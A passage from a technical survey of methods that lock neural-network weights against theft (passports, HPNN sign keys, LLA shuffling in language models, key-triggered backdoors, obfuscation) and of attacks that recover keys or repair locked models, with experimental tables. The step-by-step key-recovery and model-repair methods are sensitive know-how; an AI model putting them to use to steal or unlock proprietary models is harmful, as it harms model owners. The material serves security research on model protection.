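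This simple version restores much of the accuracy, but it works poorly when a gamma needs to be negative, because training tends not to change the signs. Chen and colleagues therefore added a small two-layer network to each replaced layer. It takes all the layer's gammas as input and adds a correction to each, which lets training change many of them together. When training ends, the corrected gammas are fixed numbers, so the attacker can save them and discard the extra network.

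| Network and image set | Attacker's training images | Accuracy with the passport | Gammas and betas trained directly | With the extra network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.20% | 83.62% | 88.16% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 90.20% | 64.82% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 75.05% | 70.73% | 73.26% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 75.05% | 53.91% | 70.12% |
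| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10% of the set | 55.43% | 24.93% | 47.85% |

The AlexNet had five passport layers and the ResNets had ten. The attack left a larger gap on Caltech-256, which contains photographs of 256 kinds of object.

Hiding more layers didn't help much. An attack with 5,000 images left a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers at 92.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from 94.81%. Chen and colleagues don't compare this with training a new network on the same images, but in the DeepSteal experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on slightly fewer images without stolen weights reached only about 73%. Most of the locked model's value therefore seems to lie in the readable kernels.

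The attacker doesn't need the owner's training images either. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it using 5,000 others. The recovered model was 91.05% accurate, compared with 93.12% for the original, even though about 93% of its gammas had the opposite sign to the owner's. The same kernels can evidently work with very different sets of gammas.

The direct version of this attack is much like the one Fan and colleagues tried, but it worked far better. On CIFAR-100, their attacker recovered about 35% to 38% accuracy on ResNet-18 with all the training data, while Chen and colleagues reached 70.73% with a tenth of it. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues were testing forged ownership claims, so their attacker also tried to change the signs that encode the owner's message, which a thief who only wants a working model doesn't need to do.

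Frankle and colleagues had already shown that training gamma and beta alone can make a network fairly accurate. They froze the kernels at random values and trained only the BatchNorm parameters on CIFAR-10. A 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5% accuracy with 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters trained, and an 866-layer one reached 82%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the 866-layer network gave only 56%. Part of the effect came from gammas near zero, which switched off between a quarter and a half of the channels.

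Those networks learned from the full training set, so the results don't show how few images an attacker needs. But the attacker's task should be much easier, because a locked model's kernels already detect useful features. Chen and colleagues' results with 1,000 images support this.

Chen and colleagues suggest placing passport layers at secret, random locations as a defence. That would help only if the locked file contained believable gammas and betas in those layers, as in the face recognition lock. Even then, an attacker could retrain the parameters of every BatchNorm layer, which are still a very small part of the network.

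### A separate passport for each customer

*Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) redesigned passports to resist the extra-network attack. It tied the owner's passport more tightly to the trained weights to make it harder for a forger to claim ownership. Each customer gets a passport with an identity picture hidden in it, but also a version of the model that runs without a passport.

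*CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) makes the passport necessary again and uses a chameleon hash to give each customer a different one. An ordinary hash function turns a file into a short code, and it is practically impossible to find two files with the same code. A chameleon hash has a secret key that lets its holder find such pairs.

The owner first trains a master model whose hidden signature is the hash of the owner's passport combined with a certificate containing a copyright notice. For each customer, the owner then makes a new passport and adjusts the small network that turns it into gammas and betas. With the secret key, the owner can calculate a new certificate so that the new passport and certificate together have the same hash. Customers can show that their passports are genuine, but they can't issue new ones. If a copy leaks, the owner tries each customer's passport on it to find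 the source.

This step needs no training data. On one graphics card, making five customer versions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 took about 10 minutes, compared with about 106 minutes to train the master model.

Earlier designs did not distinguish well between passports, because averaging removes most of their detail. In a test version that computed gammas only in the old way, one customer's passport ran another customer's model at 92.51% accuracy. CHIP therefore also adds a compressed copy of the passport directly to the gammas and betas, which reduced accuracy with a mismatched passport to less than 21%.

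The table compares the three passport designs on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10.

| Design | Ordinary network | Correct passport | Wrong passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 2019 | 94.85% | 94.62% | about 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 (private branch) | 95.15% | 93.66% | 9.83% |
| CHIP, 2025 | 95.00% | 94.79% | below 21% (another customer's) |

On average, predictions with a CHIP passport took about a third longer than with an ordinary network.

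Xu, Cui and Chang tested CHIP against random passports, which gave an average of 10.15% on AlexNet, and against forgers who already had a genuine passport. They didn't test or cite the attack by Chen and colleagues, and nothing in CHIP's design seems to prevent it. The hash and certificate protect the passport, but an attacker who replaces the passport layer doesn't use a passport, and the gammas and betas are still fixed numbers that training can find.

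### What the means and variances reveal

Hiding the means and variances instead would be even weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy calculate the final values by running batches of training inputs through the finished network and averaging what they observe, which requires no labels. If gamma and beta are readable, a thief can do the same with similar pictures, working forward from the first layer.

Leaving the means and variances in the file is also risky, because they contain information about the hidden gammas and betas. Suppose two channels feed the next layer, which computes their sum and their difference. If the stored means of the sum and difference are 5 and 1, the two channels must average 3 and 2. The thief can work this out without any pictures, and it narrows down the gammas and betas that produced those channels.

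*On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers* (2026) uses stored statistics in this way to replace gammas and betas that carry a watermark. The method solves a linear problem for each BatchNorm layer separately to match the expected mean and spread. The new values are probably not the best for the network's task, but they could be a better starting point for retraining than gammas of 1 and betas of 0. The paper applies the method to watermarks, not to locked models.

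An owner could avoid the leak by deleting the statistics, or by using GroupNorm, which calculates the mean and variance for each input instead of storing them. Either way, an attacker could still train gamma and beta on labelled images.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Language models usually have no BatchNorm layers. Transformers use LayerNorm or RMSNorm instead. LayerNorm standardises each token's values separately, while RMSNorm only divides them by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). Both then multiply each value by a learned gamma, and LayerNorm also adds a beta.

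The division can't be replaced by a fixed multiplication because the divisor depends on the input. For example, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13) before applying gamma. Mao and colleagues therefore found that their method for disguising BatchNorm layers didn't work for LayerNorm, so they had to add another step to hide its input.

Layer normalisation stores no means or variances to hide, but its gamma and beta can still be folded into a neighbouring layer. In a transformer, this is usually the matrix that comes next. Multiplying each column of that matrix by the corresponding gamma gives the same result as applying the gammas separately, so hiding them leaves one unknown factor per column.

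The number of unknowns is again small. A language model with 8 billion weights, 32 blocks, two RMSNorm layers in each block, one more at the end, and 4,096 values per token has 266,240 gammas, or about 0.003% of its weights. If the owner fine-tuned the model from a public checkpoint, the attacker could start with the checkpoint's gammas, which are probably close to the hidden ones, and might not need to train them at all. The passport experiments cover only classifiers of images, 3D shapes and graphs, so they don't test this.

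## Can a key be built into the neurons?

A hidden gamma with the wrong sign can ruin a whole channel. Chakraborty and colleagues build a lock that uses only signs, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), into a network during training. Each key bit sets the sign of one neuron's input. The key stays inside a chip, which applies it while the network runs.

### One key bit per neuron

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds an offset and passes the sum through ReLU. HPNN gives some neurons a key bit K, which is 0 or 1, and changes their sums to

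z = (−1)^K × (weighted inputs + offset)

A key bit K of 1 flips the sign of a neuron's sum, while a K of 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1, offset 1 and key bit 0. For the input (3, 2), its sum is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5, and ReLU outputs 5. With the wrong key bit, the sum is −5 and ReLU outputs 0. The wrong bit would also make a neuron with a negative sum output a positive value when it should output 0.

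The owner publishes the trained weights. Chakraborty and colleagues report that using them without the key lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points, depending on the network and the image set.

In a plain layer, the flips hardly restrict training. Reversing the sign of a sum has the same effect as reversing the signs of the neuron's weights and offset, so weights of −2 and 1 with offset −1 and key bit 1 give the same neuron as above. An owner could add the same lock to a finished network, without retraining, by reversing these signs in the chosen neurons. Anyone who learns the key can undo the reversals and run the network on any chip. A thief needs to find the key only once, because every chip that runs the published file has to apply the same one.

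### Reading a key bit at the switching point

In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues showed how to find the key with a legally bought device. The attacker has the locked file and uses the device as an oracle that returns a score for each class, but needs no training data.

Suppose the neuron above shares its layer with a second neuron with two weights of 1 and no offset. For the input (1, 3), the first neuron's sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. This is the neuron's switching point, where ReLU changes from blocking values to letting them through. Zero is the same with either sign, so the attacker can find this point from the weights without knowing the key bit. The key bit determines which side of the point the neuron is active on.

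| Input | Sum before the flip | Output if the key bit is 0 | Output if the key bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 3.03) | −0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.03, 2.97) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The attacker sees only the network's final scores, not the first neuron's output. But all three inputs give the second neuron a sum of exactly 4, so its contribution stays the same whatever its key bit is. Any change in the scores must come from the first neuron. If the scores change at (1.03, 2.97), the first neuron's key bit is 0, and if they change at (0.97, 3.03), it is 1.

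In a real network, the attacker can find the switching point using only the locked file. A program draws a random line through the space of possible inputs, looks for two points on it where the neuron's sum has opposite signs, and repeatedly halves the gap between them. It then solves linear equations to find a direction that changes this neuron's sum without changing any other sum in the layer. The attacker sends the oracle only the switching point and one input on each side of it.

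Neurons in later layers also have switching points, but the positions of these points depend on the key bits of all the earlier layers. The attack therefore starts with the first hidden layer and works forward. A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, and the attacker's steps are small enough to avoid that, so the attack can treat a deep neuron as if it were connected directly to the input.

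### When a neuron can't be moved alone

The equations don't always have a solution. With two inputs and three neurons, the attacker usually can't change one sum while keeping the other two fixed. The same problem arises in a convolutional layer that turns 3 channels into 64 of the same size, since it has about 21 times as many outputs as inputs. Switched-off neurons in earlier layers make the problem worse by blocking some of the changes.

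Li and colleagues guess the remaining bits by replacing each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1. They send random inputs to the oracle and train only these numbers until the locked network's outputs match the oracle's. A positive result means a key bit of 0, and a negative result means 1. The guesses are least certain for numbers close to zero.

A single wrong bit would misplace the switching points of later layers, so the attack checks each layer before moving on. It calculates where neurons in the next layer should switch and queries the oracle at several points around each position. The oracle's scores bend where a neuron switches, so if they change linearly, the predicted position is probably wrong. The layer passes if most of the predicted bends appear. Otherwise the attack flips the least certain bits, first one at a time and then in larger combinations, until the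 layer passes. After the last hidden layer, it compares the two networks' outputs directly.

### Every key bit recovered

Li and colleagues attacked four kinds of network, each at three key lengths, and recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest keys. The MLP is a small network of fully connected layers, LeNet is a small convolutional network, and the vision transformer is modified to use ReLU. The MLP and LeNet classify MNIST digits, and the other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

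| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the key | Average with wrong keys | Bits found by the learned guess alone | Queries for the full attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100% | 156 | 0.2 seconds |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 444 | 0.4 seconds |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 1,166 | 6.5 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
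| ResNet-18 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 17,296 | 4 minutes |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 12,864 | 16 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

In the MLP, each extra key bit required exactly three more queries, one for each row of the earlier example, so a longer key added almost no protection. The larger networks required many more queries because the switching-point test failed more often, and the attack spent most of its time checking and correcting guesses.

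Being able to read the weights makes the attack much easier. Li and colleagues cite a leading method for reconstructing a network from its answers alone. It needs more than two million queries to recover part of a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons.

In the ResNet-18 test, the lock gave little protection even without an attack. Wrong keys left accuracy at about 95%, so a thief could have run the file with a random key. Most key bits hardly affected the outputs, which also explains why the learned guess did little better than chance. The full attack still found those bits because it looks for the exact positions of the bends. Li and colleagues locked only 196 randomly chosen neurons, one per key bit, which is a small part of a ResNet-18. The much larger drops in accuracy that Chakraborty and colleagues report presumably come from locks that affected more of the network.

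The attack relies on the sharp corner in ReLU and on seeing the oracle's scores. A device that returned only the winning class would hide most of the small changes. Li and colleagues argue, but don't test, that their method also works on locks that multiply a neuron's sum by some other number, change single weights or offsets, or put the key in convolutional layers.

### Shuffling neurons in a language model

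The same researchers later tried HPNN on language models. In *LLA*, Li and colleagues found that random sign flips usually made the models only slightly worse. Language models can lose many of their parts with little effect, but they depend heavily on a few unusually large values, called outliers. The paper cites a study of Llama-7B in which suppressing six outliers did more damage than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

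LLA therefore locks the neurons that produce outliers. These neurons are in one feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer block where one matrix expands each token's list of values and a second matrix shrinks it again. The chip uses the key to rearrange the neurons' outputs in groups of 16 before they reach the second matrix. The owner reorders that matrix in advance to match the order the right key produces.

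With only this shuffle, an attacker could switch off one neuron at a time to find the few that matter, then try every order of those few. LLA prevents this by mixing the values before the shuffle. For two values a and b, the mixing gives

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Mixing turns an outlier of 8 and a neighboring 0 into two values of about 5.7. The full version spreads the outliers over all the protected neurons, so each neuron matters about equally, and the second matrix undoes the mixing. A key for 2,048 neurons has 7,168 bits and adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

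Li and colleagues tested the lock on four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Wrong keys made all of them unusable. Their best attack spent up to two hours training a reordering of the neurons to match an oracle's outputs. It put at most 86% of the neurons back in place when the lock protected 256, and at most 38% when the lock protected 8,192. When they replaced the shuffle with sign flips but kept the mixing, the attack recovered up to 100% of the key bits.

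Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could, without finding the order, train a replacement for the whole protected block by imitating the oracle. If the model came from a public checkpoint, the attacker might be able to copy the missing block from there, because LLA leaves all the other blocks unlocked.

### Networks that learn to ignore the key

A network trained with a key won't necessarily need it. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) shows this with a lock that multiplies the values inside a network by factors computed from the key. Any mixture of the owner's small set of secret number patterns is a valid key, but a list of random numbers is not.

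Yan first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with valid keys only. It scored 90.4% with a valid key and 90.1% with a wrong one, which Yan calls key absorption. Training included no wrong keys, so nothing stopped it from making the later layers insensitive to the factors. When the lock added the key to the values instead, accuracy was 84.4% with valid keys and 31.7% with wrong ones. But the model also scored 84.4% with no key, and a thief who has the file can leave out the key.

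The remedy is to train on wrong keys too. Yan added an eleventh class, "reject", and trained the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong. Accuracy stayed at 90.3% with a valid key and was 0% with a wrong or missing one.

That zero probably overstates the protection. Yan explains that the network can satisfy this training by raising the reject score, without changing which of the ten real classes ranks highest. A thief could then delete the reject score and take the next-best answer. A variant with a separate reject signal supports this, because it still picked the right class 86.2% of the time with a wrong key.

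Language models have no classes to reject, so Yan trained GPT-2 to spread its predictions over the whole vocabulary when the key was missing. Perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, was 14.8 with a valid key and about 42,000 without one. Deleting an output would not help an attacker here, but Yan says that none of these locks withstands an attacker who has the weights and a little labelled data.

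### Passwords, decoys and scale factors

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *EdgePro*, also train a network to fail without its key. They choose a few neurons at random in each layer and hold them at fixed values, whatever the input. The key, which they call "passwords", lists these neurons, their values and a scale factor for each layer. A neuron in the next layer then computes

output = scale × ReLU(weighted sum of the free neurons + offset + total of the fixed values)

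The network learns half of the training images with correct labels while the neurons are held in place, and the other half with wrong labels while the neurons are released. With the passwords, its accuracy is within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. The method adds 60% as much delay as competing methods do.

The formula suggests a way around the lock. Suppose the free neurons contribute 3, the offset is −5, the fixed values total 4 and the scale is 1.5. The sum is 2, so the output is 1.5 × 2 = 3. An ordinary neuron with an offset of −1 gives the same sum, and the next layer's weights can absorb the factor of 1.5. An attacker with an oracle could therefore keep all the weights and train only an offset and an on-off switch for each neuron until the answers match the oracle's.

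Chen and colleagues assume that the thief can read the device's memory at any time. Such a thief could feed several pictures to a licensed device and look for neurons that have the same value every time. Many neurons are often at zero, but one that stays at 2.7 for every picture is almost certainly part of the key.

An owner could add new neurons instead of controlling existing ones. These confusion neurons would send misleading values to the next layer, and the key would determine which ones to switch off. In a ReLU network, an attacker with an oracle could identify the confusion neurons using the check from the HPNN attack. The oracle's scores bend at a real neuron's switching point, but a neuron that the key has switched off causes no bend.

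In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), the owner multiplies some of the network's values and leaves a later layer to undo the change, but the model file contains only part of the correction. The user's credential supplies the rest. If the total correction is to divide by 6, for example, the file might divide by 2 and the credential by 3. The owner derives the missing factors from a master key and a random number for each model. The most detailed version of the scheme has a separate factor for each neuron or channel. The thief's task is then similar to finding hidden gammas, which an attacker can retrain with a small set of images.

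### Shuffled pictures

A key can also scramble a network's input. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, divide each picture into small square blocks and use the key to change every block in the same way. They train the network on the changed pictures, so it learns to work with pictures changed this way.

Three changes were tested. The first shuffles the values in each block. A 4 by 4 block has 48 values, three for each pixel. The second inverts chosen values, so a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255 becomes 55. The third encrypts chosen values. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 95.45% on CIFAR-10, and the locked versions scored as follows.

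| Change | Block size | Right key | Wrong key | Unchanged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 2 by 2 | 94.76% | 36.36% | 31.43% |
| Shuffle | 4 by 4 | 92.58% | 20.23% | 27.77% |
| Shuffle | 16 by 16 | 77.24% | 10.57% | 13.36% |
| Inversion | 4 by 4 | 93.41% | 12.67% | 12.17% |
| Inversion | 16 by 16 | 92.68% | 88.27% | 89.00% |
| Encryption | 4 by 4 | 92.29% | 18.38% | 37.06% |

Larger blocks allow longer keys, but shuffling them destroys more of the picture and lowers accuracy even with the right key. Inversion in 16 by 16 blocks has a 768-bit key, yet using a wrong key lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. The network evidently learned to recognise objects whichever values were inverted, much as Yan's network learned to ignore its key.

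MaungMaung and Kiya also tested an attacker who starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries at a time and keeps each swap that improves accuracy on labelled pictures. For 4 by 4 blocks, this takes 1,128 tests. The attack raised accuracy to 80.97% against encryption, 37.44% against inversion and 25.66% against shuffling. Encrypted values carry almost no information, so the attacker mainly has to find which values are unencrypted.

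The result for inversion probably makes the lock look stronger than it is. Swapping entries never changes how many of the key bits are 1, so a search that starts with the wrong number of 1s can't reach the right key. Testing each bit separately, as in the attack on the binary network, would avoid this problem. Near the right key, that search would get clear feedback, because a single wrong bit lowers accuracy by 9.68 percentage points on average.

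An attacker with an oracle could undo the shuffle much faster, although the paper doesn't consider one. The attacker could start with an all-black picture, which shuffling doesn't change, and brighten one value in the same position in every block. The key moves that value to one of 48 positions, so the attacker can use the locked file to compute the scores for all 48 and see which set matches the oracle's. Repeating this for every position would reveal the whole key in about 48 queries, even though there are about 10⁶¹ possible orders.

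### Shuffled feature maps

The same two researchers then moved the shuffle inside the network in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*. They rearrange the values in the feature maps, which one layer passes to the next. Feature maps have 64 to 512 channels instead of an image's three, so even a 2 by 2 block contains 256 to 2,048 values. The key can therefore be much longer without blurring the picture over a large area.

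| Where ResNet-18 shuffles | Values per block | Right key | Wrong key | Key found by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 256 | 94.83% | 10.74% | 20.17% |
| After the first group of layers | 256 | 95.38% | 9.64% | 16.35% |
| After the second group | 512 | 95.16% | 10.64% | 23.58% |
| After the third group | 1,024 | 95.39% | 10.16% | 50.13% |
| After the fourth group | 2,048 | 95.21% | 11.36% | 89.30% |

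This lock lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point for the legitimate user, and a wrong key reduces it to about chance. But the two longest keys were the easiest to replace with another working key. After the fourth group, ResNet-18 only averages each channel and applies one last layer. Averaging ignores where a value lies within its channel, so the network probably gives nearly the same answer for many different orders of the values.

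A ResNet-18 has few feature maps to try, which weakens the researchers' argument that an attacker wouldn't know which one the key shuffles. Every layer before the shuffle works without the key, so an attacker could calculate exactly what enters the shuffle for any picture, then train a reordering to match an oracle, as Li and colleagues did with LLA.

### A trigger from the hardware

A backdoor is a hidden response trained into a network, usually to make it misbehave when the input contains a particular pattern. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reverse the idea, so that the network works properly only when the pattern is there. The pattern is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels derived from a device's hardware fingerprint, such as the response of a physical unclonable function. During training, pictures with the patch have their correct labels and pictures without it have random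 wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested the lock against an attacker who knows about it and uses labelled pictures to search for a patch that restores accuracy. The last column of the table shows the network's accuracy with the attacker's patch.

| Network and image set | Ordinary network | With the owner's patch | Without a patch | With the attacker's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% |
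| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.35% | 69.90% | 13.74% | 68.41% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 99.06% | 98.55% | 9.40% | 97.62% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 56.27% | 53.03% | 5.76% | 14.10% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 58.46% | 57.19% | 5.86% | 47.53% |

The text of the paper gives 91.84% for the first attack instead of 94.26%, but either figure means the lock failed. The attacker doesn't need to copy the fingerprint, because a different patch can have the same effect. The search used labelled pictures from the test set, which may have inflated the results somewhat. An attacker without labels could get them by sending pictures to a licensed device.

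To resist this attack, Yang and colleagues trained the networks on pictures with heavy random noise and used the most common prediction over many noisy copies of each input. This technique, randomized smoothing, guarantees that no sufficiently small change to a picture can alter the prediction. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 then reached only 14.18% accuracy with the attacker's patch, about the same as with no patch. But accuracy with the owner's patch also fell, to 78.48%. On GTSRB it fell from 98.55% to 62.75%, and on Tiny ImageNet it fell to 18.52%, compared with 12.18% without a patch.

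The guarantee also covers only changes too small to alter the network's predictions. The owner's patch has to alter them, so it is too large for the guarantee to cover, and a thief's patch could be just as large.

*LymphNode* (2026) hides its key in much smaller changes to the picture. It reads the sixth binary digit after the point in each of a chosen set of values from the first convolutional layer. A value of 0.40, for example, is 25.6 sixty-fourths. The whole part, 25, is odd, so the digit is 1. Lowering the value to 0.38 gives 24.32 sixty-fourths, and 24 is even, so the digit becomes 0. An authorised user adjusts the picture invisibly until all the digits match the key. An ordinary picture has almost no chance of matching a long key by accident. But if the comparison is a separate step in the software, a thief who runs the file on their own computer can remove that step and avoid having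 to match the key.

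## Can a thief repair a locked model without finding the key?

A thief only needs accurate predictions, and many other sets of weights would work almost as well as the owner's. For example, when attackers retrained a passport-locked network, it worked again even though most of its gammas had the opposite sign to the owner's.

A locked file is also much closer to a working model than an encrypted file. AdvParams changes only a few dozen weights, and CoreLocker changes 5%. The thief can therefore try to repair the model with ordinary training, which needs labelled examples but no key. The Austrian research centre SCCH (2024), which developed a lock that makes a network inaccurate on a cloned machine, calls such fine-tuning attacks on partly encrypted networks a major threat, but considers attacks that use known parts of the original unlikely to succeed.

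### Training the locked model further

In the usual test, the attacker has between 1% and 10% as many labelled images as the owner and trains the locked network on them. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For comparison, the last row shows a network that Rakin and colleagues trained from scratch in the DeepSteal experiments.

| Starting point | Attacker's images | Accuracy after training |
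|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock, small convolutional network | 5,000 | about 10% |
| AdvParams, ResNet | 1,000 | 43.80% |
| CoreLocker, DenseNet-40 | 5,000 | 33.9% |
| CoreLocker, ResNet-164 | 5,000 | 35.1% |
| CoreLocker, VGG-19 | 5,000 | 39.5% |
| HPNN | 5,000 | 78.53% |
| New ResNet-18, no stolen weights | about 4,000 | 72.68% |

In the Deep-Lock and CoreLocker tests, the attacker's network was more than 30 percentage points less accurate than the new network, which was trained on fewer images. The comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differ, but a thief would probably have done better by deleting the stolen weights and starting again. Papers on these locks present such results as evidence of robustness, but the tests show only that one way of using the weights failed, and a thief might still have got a better model another way.

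The papers on Deep-Lock, AdvParams, CoreLocker and EdgePro don't report the accuracy of a new network trained on the attacker's images, or of a public checkpoint fine-tuned on them, which would often be higher. Without these comparisons, low accuracy after an attempted repair could mean that the lock is strong, that the attacker had too little data, or that the training was badly set up.

The AdvParams attack also stopped early, since the model was still improving when Xue and colleagues ended training after 100 epochs. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 44.02% to 51.14% in the last ten epochs, and on the traffic signs it reached 61.66%.

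Training can't quickly repair the locked network, even though only 47 of its weights are wrong. One likely reason is that the locked network assigns high probabilities to wrong answers, so the first training steps are large and change the intact weights too. The thief then has to reteach the network from 1,000 images what it had learned from 50,000. A thief who knew how AdvParams works could instead penalise every change to a weight, so that training repaired a few weights and left the rest alone. The published tests don't include this attack.

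Deep-Lock is different because it scrambles the bits of every weight. This makes many weights enormous and leaves retraining with nothing useful to start from. Alam and colleagues found that accuracy never rose above chance on any of their three image sets, which suggests that the locked file is useless to an attacker who can only retrain it. But a thief with 10% of the data could still train a new network from scratch, and on MNIST that network would be well over 90% accurate.

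Alam and colleagues also quote the HPNN results, including 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST. Chakraborty and colleagues describe HPNN as robust against fine-tuning, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker did slightly better than the new network in the table. The small difference could come from the extra images or the choice of network, so it's unclear whether the locked weights helped.

Chen and colleagues tested EdgePro against an attacker who had 10% of the test images and trained for only 10 or 20 epochs. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the attack recovered about a quarter as much accuracy from EdgePro as from competing locks. Giving the attacker ten times as much data raised accuracy by a relative increase of only 42% on average. Because the training was so short, it is hard to tell how much of this resistance would last if the attacker trained for longer.

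Chen and colleagues also searched for passwords that would work in place of the real ones. They used a small MNIST network, assumed that the attacker knew the scale factors, and stopped each search after 48 hours. When the lock held only one neuron at a fixed value, the search could find a substitute, and in one case the substitute restored 97.90% accuracy. With two neurons the search took about 46 times as long, and with three it often ran out of time. But an attacker who could adjust all the neurons' offsets together by training might not need to search through combinations.

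### Removing suspicious weights

Many papers also test pruning, which deletes the weights or neurons that seem to matter least. Engineers normally use it to shrink a network, but the attacker hopes it will also delete whatever the lock changed.

| Lock | Share removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 10% to 90% of weights | at most 17.65% accuracy on three image sets |
| CoreLocker | 20% or 40% | at most 1.04 points above the locked accuracy of about 10% |
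| EdgePro | up to 20% of neurons | 9.85% accuracy on average over four image sets |

These results are weak evidence about security, because pruning is poorly suited to undoing these locks. AdvParams pushes its chosen weights towards the ends of their layer's range, while pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. CoreLocker has already removed the most important weights, and deleting more can't bring them back. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the attack fails.

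On MNIST, EdgePro's accuracy without the passwords rose as Chen and colleagues removed more neurons, retraining the network after each pruning. They suggest that retraining such a small network was close to training a new one.

### Would a thief with data need the model?

Wang and colleagues give their attacker only limited data, because anyone with plenty could train a competitive model without stealing one. Designers can use this argument to dismiss repair attacks altogether, on the grounds that a thief can't retrain the stolen model without data and could use that data to train a new model instead.

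Anyone with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images can train a ResNet-18 to about 95% accuracy, so they have no reason to steal one. A thief with no images and no way to get any can't retrain the locked network at all.

Most thieves would be somewhere in between, and stolen weights can help them a lot. In the DeepSteal experiments, knowing the signs of most of the weights raised a copy's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the readable kernels were similarly helpful in the attack on passport layers. Without the weights, a thief would probably need several times as many images to do as well.

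An attacker with an oracle can also use it to label ordinary photographs from the internet, which may cost far less than the owner paid for the original training set.

The argument is weakest for language models, which learn most of what they know from a very large general collection of text. *Locking Pretrained Weights* describes models that Apple researchers trained on 140 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on 41 million, about 3,400 times fewer. Nobody could train a useful general language model from scratch on 41 million tokens, but that is plenty to adapt an existing one.

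If the thief can fine-tune a good public checkpoint on the same data, the stolen weights are worth only the improvement they bring over that. But the thief can also combine the two. CoreLocker, for example, leaves zeros where weights are missing, so the thief could replace them with the checkpoint's values before any training. None of the fine-tuning tests above covers this.

An owner can measure how much a locked file helps a thief by comparing the best accuracy the thief can reach with and without the file, given the same data and the same public checkpoint, if there is one. If the two accuracies are equal for every amount of data a thief might have, the file's readable weights add nothing to that attack. The owner can't measure this difference from the model's accuracy just after the theft or from a single fine-tuning run.

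### Copying a model from its answers

Someone with a working, unlocked copy can ignore the weights and train a new network to imitate it, by sending the copy many inputs and recording its answers. If the copy returns a score for every class, each answer contains more information than a label alone. For example, a score of 70% for "cat" and 25% for "dog" also shows that the picture looks somewhat like a dog.

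A weight lock can't stop a thief from training an imitation on the answers of a paying customer's copy, because that copy has to answer correctly. The lock helps only if the thief queries the locked model, since an imitation trained on its wrong answers will also be wrong. Chen and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST with two published attacks, one that uses the model's score for each class and one that uses only the top class. They report 100% accuracy for copies of an unprotected network and less than 10% for copies of a locked one.

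One proposed defense adds noise to the unlocked network's outputs, using an earlier method called GONE. In a test against the attack that uses scores, the copy reached only 11.85% accuracy. But an attacker who records only the winning class should still get mostly correct labels, because the noise must usually leave the correct class in first place to keep the customer's predictions accurate. And if the noise is added by a separate step in software on the attacker's own device, the attacker may be able to remove it.

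*Locking Pretrained Weights* assumes that copying a language model from its outputs costs about as much as pretraining a comparable one, and accepts that no lock can stop an attacker who can afford either. Copying only a narrow ability, such as sorting customer complaints, should take far fewer queries.

### Making a model expensive to adapt

Some owners want to publish a model that anyone can run but few can retrain, for instance to stop people from removing its restrictions. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* proposes a lock for this purpose, called DLR-Lock, that uses no key.

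The simplest way to make training harder is to change the weights without changing the outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3. For the input 5, it outputs 30. If the owner divides the first weight by 100 and multiplies the second by 100, the weights become 0.02 and 300, and the output is still 30. But a training step that adds 0.01 to the first weight now changes the output to 45, while the same step in the original network would change it to only 30.15, so training becomes unstable unless the steps are tiny.

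An attacker can easily undo this by comparing the sizes of the weights in the two layers and rescaling them. Owners can also insert a matrix A between two layers that have no ReLU between them, and cancel it with its inverse:

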